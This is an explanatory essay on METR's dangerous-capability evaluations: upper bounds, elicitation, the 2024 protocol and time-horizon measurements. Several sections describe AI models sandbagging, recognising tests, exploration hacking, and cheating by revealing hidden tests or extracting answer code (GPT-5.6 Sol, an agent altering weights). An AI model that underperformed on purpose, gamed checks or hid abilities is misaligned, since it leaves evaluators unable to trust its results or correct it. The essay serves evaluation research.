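# METR's capability evaluations and the case for upper bounds

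## Why METR tested what models can do before what they tend to do

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. It began as ARC Evals, a small project that Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center, with advice from the center's chief executive, Paul Christiano, and from Holden Karnofsky. METR says it aims to find and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well countermeasures work, so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. It focuses most on the danger that developers lose control of their own systems. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office pays for a little. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it free use of their models.

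For most of its history METR measured capability and left propensity to others. A model's capability is what it can do when set up and prompted to do its best. Its propensity is what it tends to do, and how often, when it could act otherwise. A chatbot that can explain how to pick a lock but nearly always declines to has the capability but a low propensity. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats both as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which means that it would break if someone struck it. On this account, a capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task gets harder, and a propensity in how it changes with the incentives.

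Success at a task shows that a model can do at least that much, which is a lower bound on its capability. An upper bound is a level of ability that testers have shown, with some stated confidence, the model does not exceed. Upper bounds are much harder to establish, because a model may fail only because the testers tested it badly. This makes elicitation important. Elicitation means using prompting, tooling and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) to bring out a model's full ability.

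### The inability argument

Evaluators work from threat models, specific accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. The one that ARC Evals started with was autonomous replication, in which a model survives on a cloud server, obtains money and computing power, and uses them to make more copies of itself. For a model to do harm this way by its own action, it has to be able to do it, it has to attempt it, and the safeguards around it have to fail. Write A for the ability, T for the attempt and F for the failure of safeguards. Then

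P(harm) = P(A) × P(T, given A) × P(F, given A and T) ≤ P(A).

The inequality holds because the second and third factors are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. If testers are 99% sure that a model lacks the ability, the chance of harm by this route is at most 1%, even if the model is malicious and the safeguards fail completely. This reasoning, called the inability argument, doesn't require testers to find out what the model tends to do.

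The bound is uninformative once the model is able to cause the harm, because P(A) is then 1 and the inequality only limits the chance of harm to 100%. The bound also covers only the harm the testers considered. A threat model they left out needs its own calculation, and so does misuse, where a person makes the attempt and the question is what the model's ability adds to theirs.

ARC Evals gave "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a simple safety case that an experiment could check. Its testers gave models relatively basic tasks that replication seemed to require, such as installing an open-source language model on a server. A model that can't complete a necessary step can't replicate autonomously. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps, though ARC Evals cautioned that its tests were not yet robust and that it had not fine-tuned the models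 to fix their weaknesses.

### METR's reasons, and other people's

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Barnes explained that METR is interested in whichever evaluation is "most load-bearing" for the belief that AI systems are safe. At that point it was capability evaluation. Later it might be alignment evaluation, which estimates how likely a model is to be trying to do something bad, or control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would hold against a model that was trying.

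The condition rested on a judgement about the models of the day, which Barnes told Filan could do nothing very bad even if they were nefarious and trying their best. She was considering the case with no safeguards, in which someone leaks the model and someone else puts it to the worst use they can find. She described this as a control evaluation with no controls.

She also thought that the other kinds of test depend on this one. To run a control evaluation, testers need to know how strong an adversary the safeguards must hold against. For an alignment evaluation, they may need to know how well a model understands its own training, because that limits how elaborate a deception it could keep up. If they cannot measure ability properly, neither result is worth much. This seems right, but capability tests also depend on propensity, because a score is only as good as the assumption that the model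 made an effort.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, Barnes added a more practical reason. A model's good behaviour depends on how that version was trained and what filters surround it. Someone who steals the model can fine-tune the refusals away, and someone inside the company may have access to a version that never had them. Those risks depend on the most that the model could do after any cheap improvement, so a low propensity to misbehave in the public product is little reassurance.

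Another argument for testing capabilities first comes from Evan Hubinger rather than METR. His essay "When can we trust model evaluations?" (2023), to which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* later responded, sketched a way to decide whether to train the next model. Developers would go ahead if capability tests indicated that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and would otherwise test whether it would try. Hubinger also argued that capability tests are harder to fool. A deceptive model would find it hard to hide an ability while its testers were training it on that very task, but it could quite easily pretend to be well-meaning. Barnes's case is about what the safety argument relied on in 2024, while Hubinger's is about which measurements can be trusted, so someone could accept either without the other.

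### What 300 clean trials are worth

An invented example shows roughly how much testing a propensity claim needs. A company wants to know how often its model, which can delete customers' files, does so without permission. It runs 300 independent trials and sees no deletions. If the true rate were p, the chance of 300 clean trials would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Over a million runs in real use, that limit allows up to about 10,000 deletions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

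Even the 1% figure holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. If it behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, running more trials will not help.

The same arithmetic applies to capability. Three hundred failed attempts at a task are compatible with a success rate of nearly 1%. But tasks differ in difficulty, which helps capability testers somewhat. A model that fails the elementary steps of a project is unlikely to complete it, so failures well below the danger level are stronger evidence than their number alone would provide. Testers can also help the model and see whether it then succeeds. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4 before its release, a person operated the web browser for the model, and the testers corrected mistakes that they expected developers to fix soon. GPT-4 still failed at the next obstacle. Barnes agreed with Filan that this was a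 soft upper bound.

Testing capabilities has only a relative advantage over testing tendencies. Voudouris and colleagues point out that there is no mature theory yet of what makes a task hard for a language model, or of which cues bring out deception. But people usually have a rough sense of which of two hacking tasks is harder, while it is less clear how to rank two temptations.

Barnes told Filan that a model that succeeds only occasionally is not very frightening, because the projects she worries about run over many sessions. But a low success rate does not prove safety in every case. Barnes allowed that a single success might be enough to do the damage, or that a model that stumbled into a more capable state might know how to prompt itself to stay there.

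### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, deliberately or not, and it is the obvious threat to any upper bound. Barnes told Filan that in a loose sense it is almost the default, since models give up, say they cannot do this kind of thing, or ask questions of a user who does not exist. But she found deliberate scheming implausible in the models of 2024. They would have had to scheme within a single forward pass, the one run through the network that produces the next fragment of text, and they could do far less there than when reasoning at length in writing.

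That reassurance weakened when OpenAI released reasoning models such as o1, which wrote out long chains of thought that outside testers could not see. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that a model with 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning could recognise a METR test from the internet, infer that its developer would not welcome a high score, and deliberately do a mediocre job. She did not think this very likely, but she worried that a weak model and a capable one hiding its ability would produce the same test result. Testers who reported "not dangerous" in that situation would be relying on what they already believed.

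Barnes's main reply is that testers can fine-tune the model. If they have worked examples of the task, they can train the model directly to reproduce them, and a model that already has the ability should pick it up quickly. To resist, it would have to arrange its thinking so that the training failed, which researchers call gradient hacking and Barnes considers very difficult. Reinforcement learning gives weaker assurance because it rewards only successes the model happens to produce. A model can avoid ever trying the strategy that would earn the reward ("exploration hacking"), and Barnes guessed in 2024 that existing models could do this fairly well if prompted to. She made the same comparison to 80,000 Hours a year later, saying that sandbagging takes much more intelligence when testers fine-tune a model to classify answers than when they use reinforcement learning.

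*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* makes a bolder version of the same argument. It proposes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and not wildly superhuman, and if people can check whether it has done the task. Its example is a computer that will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. Testers can check for the banana without knowing how to hack the computer themselves.

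Fine-tuning fails in at least two cases that Barnes described to Filan. If a task is so far beyond human ability that nobody can supply an example of success, there is nothing to train on. A model may also be unable to do a task the way humans do it but able to do it in another way that suits it better, which human examples would never bring out. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives this second problem more weight than Hubinger's gradient hacking. It notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might well do worse.

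The other problems it raises, too little data and training that does not converge, are similarly mundane.

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five of them, and tests it on the other five, which include colluding with other AI systems. If the model scores low on collusion, it might be unable to collude, or it might have sandbagged only on that task, which it was never trained on.

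Sandbagging also carries risks for the model. Redwood Research observes that underperformance on a few tasks may stand out against otherwise predictable results, while underperformance on many tasks has to persist despite the work of all the engineers trying to make the model better at its job. These risks are lowest on tasks where nobody knows what score to expect.

"We don't have good evidence of upper bounds," Barnes told Filan in 2024. She said she would be reassured if fine-tuning on a set of examples could not teach a model some skill that a dangerous task clearly requires, such as noticing that a strategy has failed. But as far as she could see, models given enough examples mostly learned to do about as well as people. The logic of the inability argument is sound, but its premise was hard to establish even for models that almost everyone thought were harmless.

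### Models that recognise tests

To sandbag on a test, a model has to notice that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a pool of 746, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, assuming they answer honestly. They do not show that models raise the question unprompted.

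What models write is a poor guide to whether they recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activations of six open-weight models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, a second AI model, acting as judge, detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal and the written remarks barely correlated across individual prompts.

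An internal signal need not affect behaviour, but some evidence suggests that recognising an evaluation does. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who had worked on a study of scheming reported that covert behaviour increased when the team removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated.

Li and colleagues describe how a model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the results of both capability and propensity tests, in either direction. In a capability test, the model may sandbag, or it may use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat. Cheating inflates the score, which is the safer error for an upper bound, though it can cause false alarms. Sandbagging is the dangerous error, but testers can at least train against it. In a propensity test, the model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the scene is a simulation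 without consequences. Training doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the tendency that testers want to measure.

Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, describe an outside evaluator that has already declined to issue a misalignment assessment of a frontier model, because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable. A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore makes capability tests less reliable and can make propensity tests unusable. This supports METR's original decision to test capabilities before propensities, as long as there are still capabilities that evaluators can show a model lacks.

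### When ability is no longer in doubt

ARC Evals anticipated the end of that period. It wrote that if a model became able to replicate, someone would have to offer another good safety argument, for instance that the model could take only certain actions and was secure against theft, or that it was demonstrably aligned. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, but has since removed it because AI systems can now do it. Barnes told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that safety cases built on inability would not work for much longer, and METR has since begun to study whether agents take actions that no human intended.

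Propensity evaluation addresses P(T, given A), a factor that capability tests don't measure. If this probability is low enough, even an able model can be safe enough to use. Barnes suggested some starting points to Filan. One is to look at what the model does and ask whether it appears to be attempting anything bad. Another is to give it chances to game its reward. A third is to deliberately build a deceptive model, put it through the company's usual training and see whether the deception survives.

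In much of what is now called propensity evaluation, red-teamers craft prompts until a model misbehaves, then report the worst case. Voudouris and colleagues object that this samples a tiny, adversarially chosen subset of possible situations, so it cannot distinguish a model that misbehaves only under contrived provocation from one that does so reliably. A successful attack proves that the behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs, and a failed attack doesn't put an upper limit on that rate. They are just as critical of capability benchmarks, because average scores don't show which difficulties defeat a model. They think testers should measure a propensity by holding the system fixed, varying the incentives (such as signs of oversight or a user's apparent malice) and mapping how the chance of the behaviour changes.

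Such methods, and some agreement on what counts as a bad result, have to be ready before the inability argument stops holding. In 2024, Barnes worried that there would be many suspicious signs, all hard to tell from ordinary training faults, and that nobody would have agreed in advance which of them should make a developer stop. This worried her more than the possibility that a brilliant schemer would pass every test.

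## The 2024 protocol for setting an upper bound on capability

In March 2024 METR published a procedure for testing whether a model's capabilities fall below a dangerous level. It consisted of an example evaluation protocol, a task suite and elicitation guidelines, all labelled version 0.1. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using these guidelines, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

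METR wanted a test whose results would meaningfully limit the risk of a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI system. Companies had to be able to commit to the test in advance, so the rules had to be specific, leave little to the judgement of a few insiders and let an outside evaluator check the work. A small team should be able to complete it in about a month with a few million dollars. METR also preferred a continuous scale to a single pass mark, because a company could then see how close its model is to a threshold, forecast the next model's score and state its safety margin in the same units.

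The protocol deals with systems that can carry out a substantial harmful project from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. Someone could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and prompt or fine-tune it to do the harm, whatever the model's own goals or tendencies. METR therefore asked testers to measure what someone could get the model to do with a moderate amount of further work, not just what it does as released.

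The protocol would miss some dangers, such as a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers, or one whose scientific advice helped people make a weapon. METR started with autonomy because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general.

### From development tasks to a result

Testers begin with development tasks, which they can study as closely as they like. They fine-tune the model, at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to keep track of long tasks. When they have improved the resulting agent as far as they reasonably can, they run it on separate test tasks to see whether the improvements carry over to tasks they did not tune it for. For each task, they budget at least twice as much for computing as a person's labour would cost.

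Testers then read every run that fell short of full marks and work out why. METR calls a failure spurious if a small, general fix would remove it, such as an ethical refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent submitting its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Testers correct spurious failures even during the final test, or count the run as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. Testers try to fix real failures on the development tasks but don't correct them in the final test.

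Some failures are harder to classify. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on others. METR called such failures tradeoffs and let testers either correct them as they would spurious failures or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remained.

The bound depends heavily on this sorting, because a tester who mistakes a fixable failure for a real one will report a model as weaker than it is. METR suggested a rough check for failures that come from a model's habits. A spurious failure should recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct it. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement. METR had not confirmed by experiment that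 failures divide up this way.

Outsiders can read the transcripts and check the sorting. They can also look for signs of gaming, such as a total score that drops after the testers exclude or rerun faulty runs, since those corrections should not lower it. METR also suggested testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless given a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the lock should not change the final score.

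An agent's results can vary a lot between runs of the same task, so testers calculate a 95% confidence interval to allow for this noise. If the interval includes the danger threshold, they repeat all the tasks until the whole interval lies below it. If that doesn't happen, they treat the model as above the threshold. They also have to correct for stopping as soon as the interval falls below the threshold, because repeated testing makes it more likely that this will happen by chance.

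A narrow interval reveals little about how dangerous the model is. METR said that the interval was not part of an argument for any particular level of risk, and that most of the uncertainty was about whether the threshold was in the right place. Moving from 95% to 99% would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

Finally, testers add a safety margin to account for improvements that might come from more elicitation or from more training before the next test. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is large enough.

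### How large the margin should be

To estimate the margin, METR measured how much models had gained from work done after their initial training. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers, two easy hacking exercises and many difficult questions. The agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point their performance had levelled off.

In the first part of the study, METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple agent program, which could only run Bash and Python commands. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version succeeded on about 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

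METR then kept the June model and improved the agent around it. It added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose by another 8 points, to about 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

METR concluded that testers must not skip basic fine-tuning and, more tentatively, that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, never trained it on human demonstrations of the tasks, and expected "substantial headroom" to remain. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. But METR had chosen some task families because a similar agent had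 already succeeded at them occasionally, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so the 26 points may be too high.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some enhancements made after training improve capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost.

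### The horizon score

METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level L holds tasks that take 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 0 has quick questions, level 4 has jobs such as replicating a machine-learning paper, and level 6 includes writing a worm and turning a network into a botnet. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the averages. The table shows one of METR's made-up examples.

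| Level | Time for a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 16 minutes | 0.94 |
| 2 | 16 to 64 minutes | 0.8 |
| 3 | about 1 to 4 hours | 0.5 |
| 4 | about 4 to 16 hours | 0.1 |
| 5 and 6 | longer | 0 |

The rates add up to L = 3.34, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60 = 4^3.34 / 60 ≈ 1.7.

The formula gives a sensible result for a model that always succeeds at levels 0 to 2 and always fails above them. Its L would be 3, and 4^3 is 64 minutes, which is where level 2 ends. When a model's results are more mixed, successes on longer tasks offset failures on shorter ones.

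Because H grows exponentially with L, modest improvements in success rate can raise H substantially. If better elicitation raised the success rate by 8 percentage points at levels 2, 3 and 4, L would rise by 0.24 and the horizon would rise from 1.7 to about 2.4 hours. This is only an illustration, since METR measured its 8-point improvement on a different set of tasks.

METR used average success partly because, as Barnes told Filan, dangerous projects need reliability over many steps. A score based on whether the model ever succeeded would also be noisy, and a company could rerun the test until it got the result it wanted. METR acknowledged that averages would be less suitable for a task such as building a bioweapon.

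The sum can also hide an odd pattern of results. In another of METR's examples, a model succeeds on only 70% of tasks lasting several minutes but on 20% of those lasting about a month, and its score of 2.8 hours looks respectable. METR said testers should assume such a score is misleading.

### The one-hour claim

METR did not think it could defend a full table matching scores to precautions, and instead offered one "very conservative" starting point. If testers ran the protocol and measured a horizon below one hour, a greater than 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm seemed unlikely. This applied to keeping the model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it, and training a successor with up to four times the effective compute (which also counts better algorithms).

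The 0.1% figure relates to an example in which a company accepts less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, which might leave less than 0.1% for the next few models. METR noted that most industries tolerate far less risk and did not recommend the number.

The claim covers only autonomous systems. It rests on the assumptions that the testers elicited the model's capabilities properly and that the tasks resemble what a dangerous project would demand, although METR admitted that the tasks were not closely tied to particular threat models. The allowance for a successor is also weak because, if Epoch AI's range is right, one good technique the testers overlooked could be worth more than a fourfold increase in compute.

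Still, an hour was a low threshold for catastrophic risk. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk that October, METR's founder Barnes (2024) said that she felt "pretty fine" about models that could not do what a person does in a day. She would probably extend that to weeks, because an agent that cannot pursue a goal coherently for a day is badly handicapped in any threat model. Her view rested on a judgement about how harm happens, which no test result could have established.

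### Failure does not prove inability

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reject upper bounds of this kind altogether. They accept that success on a task proves a lower bound, but argue that failure proves little because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full ability. A model that fails might succeed with more training or a better agent program, and one that nearly has the component skills might learn the rest from information it comes across.

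Their best example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new agent program, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. METR's study had found no comparable gain, but an average over 195 varied tasks could easily hide one in a single skill.

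METR conceded much of the point in advance. It warned that testers following its guidelines could underestimate a model if a fixable weakness never showed up as a distinct failure, or if they miscategorized a failure. They could also overestimate a model by excusing real failures. METR considered a month of fruitless effort by a company's own team only "moderately good evidence" that others would not do much better, since the team might have missed a simple trick, or the field might discover one later. Barnes answered "Basically we can't" when someone at the October talk asked how METR could be sure that a low score was not just the result of weak elicitation.

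She went on to say what METR could do. Testers can fix the obvious failures and allow for gains as large as those that elicitation produced in earlier models. If a thief would need a skilled team and good human data to make a stolen model dangerous, that is still a real barrier. This claim covers only what people could achieve with plausible effort, not everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers could in principle settle that narrower question for misuse, provided that they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They add that a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out, a risk for which the protocol has no good answer.

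In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one contributor distinguishes strict guarantees, which would hold against any future technique, from forecasts of a range of abilities. With a forecast, the top of the range must not cross an agreed threshold. METR's protocol takes the forecasting approach. Forecasting the gains from elicitation requires a record of past gains, but in 2024 METR had only one small study of two model families.

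The procedure can also fail to produce an upper bound. Later in 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" their capabilities because, even after it had worked on the agents, many of their failures still looked fixable.

### Would demonstrations serve policy better?

In a comment on *We need a science of evals*, a post by Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, a reader suggested that if upper bounds are this hard to get, perhaps testers should look for dangerous abilities and publish what they find. Demonstrating a dangerous ability requires only one setup in which the model shows it, while an upper bound requires showing that no such setup exists. The reader argued that a model that had copied itself across the internet would surely get a government's attention.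 The reader added that aeroplanes are safe because people fly them only in conditions they were designed for, which suggests controlling where AI systems operate.

The reply to the reader was that both kinds of evidence matter, because people will take "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as a sign of safety whatever testers say about the limits of a demonstration, especially when a product launch depends on the result. The reader was not fully persuaded, and answered that good teams would probably find a frightening demonstration if a model really were dangerous.

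That answer also relies on an upper bound, because a failed search for demonstrations is reassuring only if the searchers would have found the ability had it been there. Elicitation guidelines are meant to make finding it more likely. Demonstrations are probably the better way to get governments to act, and *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* predicts that demos and warning shots will drive action more than evaluations will. But a company that wants to release a model needs some reason to think the model is safe. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has asked for tests that can "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks.

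### What METR has changed

METR still tests in broadly this way. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adjusts the agent on a small development set, deals with spurious failures, and then moves to a larger test set, with six independent runs of each task. It now fits a logistic curve instead of summing over levels.

METR also has to check apparent successes more carefully. The 2024 guidelines attributed false successes mainly to memorised answers and faulty scoring. By October, Barnes was describing an agent that skipped its assigned training and instead slightly altered a model's weights, which matched the reference score very efficiently. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR began monitoring models' written reasoning that year to catch such cheating. It now flags suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword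 searches, and several people review them before it settles the score.

METR warns that its current task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Under the 2024 rule, if testers could not get the interval below a threshold in that range, they would have to treat the model as above the threshold.

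## The time-horizon measurements, 2025 to 2026

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will have a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, which succeeded METR's 2024 horizon score, and used it to compare models from six years on one scale.

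### From task times to a horizon

The study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the agent must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program scores every task.

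Skilled people then made timed attempts at the tasks. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give, so a single slow attempt has less influence. Where METR has no reliable times, it estimates the length.

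Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

H₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

When p is 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so

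H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 2^(1.39/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

Of the 13 models METR tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% time horizon, at about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if this trend continued, a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

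### A central estimate, not an upper bound

A model often succeeds at tasks longer than its time horizon. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is one hour, the formula gives the model a 23% chance on a four-hour task and a 14% chance on an eight-hour one. Its chance falls to 10% when the task takes a person nearly 13 hours.

To get an upper bound from this, testers would have to choose a success rate low enough for the harm they are worried about, take the top of the confidence interval at that rate, and add a safety margin like the one in the 2024 protocol. They would also need a reason to think that a dangerous project is at least as hard for the model as test tasks of the same length. METR took one of these steps when it judged the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it estimated at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

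The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could split the work among a thousand people.

A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a model may be entirely reliable at a particular dangerous task that takes people longer than its horizon.

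### Running out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. With the new suite, the time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the figure since 2019 stayed at about 196. METR attributed the change to the mix of tasks, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The choice of tasks therefore affects both the estimated time horizons and how fast they appear to grow.

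The table gives some of the estimates. The first four are the January figures, from before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
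| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The top of the interval is less than twice the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite was nearly saturated. She wrote that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were as long as the horizon it was trying to measure.

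A task suite cannot give an upper bound on a model's time horizon if the model solves nearly all of the tasks. The fit estimates the horizon from where successes give way to failures. If a model solved every task, raising α would always improve the fit, so the estimated horizon would grow without limit.

A few failures on very long tasks are weak evidence of an upper bound on a model's ability. If a model solves three out of five such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, even if the tasks are a random sample. With so few failures, one faulty task or one fixable habit of the model could account for much of the apparent ceiling. The successes still establish a lower bound. But to show that a model's ability stops somewhere, testers need many tasks beyond that point, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that METR had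 to build much longer ones.

### Runs in which the model cheats

When METR's reviewers confirm that a model cheated, METR normally rescores the run as a failure. This method did not give a clear result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. The technology site eWEEK reported in July 2026 that Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and that in one case it extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer.

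Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours (with an interval of 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

How to score a cheating run depends on whether the testers want a lower or an upper bound. Counting it as a failure is reasonable for a lower bound, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. For an upper bound, this is dangerous because it may underestimate a model that could have done the work without the shortcut. Counting the run as a success is more cautious, but it puts the estimate so far beyond the range of the task suite that it provides no useful limit.

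METR instead relied partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, and judged that Sol was not a major advance over the best existing models at software and research work. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focused on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended.

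Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes about two doublings, so at the current pace models would get there around the middle of 2027. That is more than a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues derived from the long-run trend.

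Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored and found none useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

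An argument that models are unable to automate AI research would have to rest on weaknesses of this kind, which are hard to quantify because no program can score the work. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. If models have gone from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, any reassurance from their failures may be short-lived.

### How good are the human times?

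The time horizon can be no more accurate than the human completion times it is based on. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour. METR offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on a task received the largest one, so most people could earn more by working slowly. Witkin calculates that METR had only about three successful times per task. He also points to METR's finding that its engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did.

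METR accepts that its human completion times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work, and says they represent someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on problems from METR's own code, the results were consistent with the time horizons as long as they measured task length by the contractors' times.

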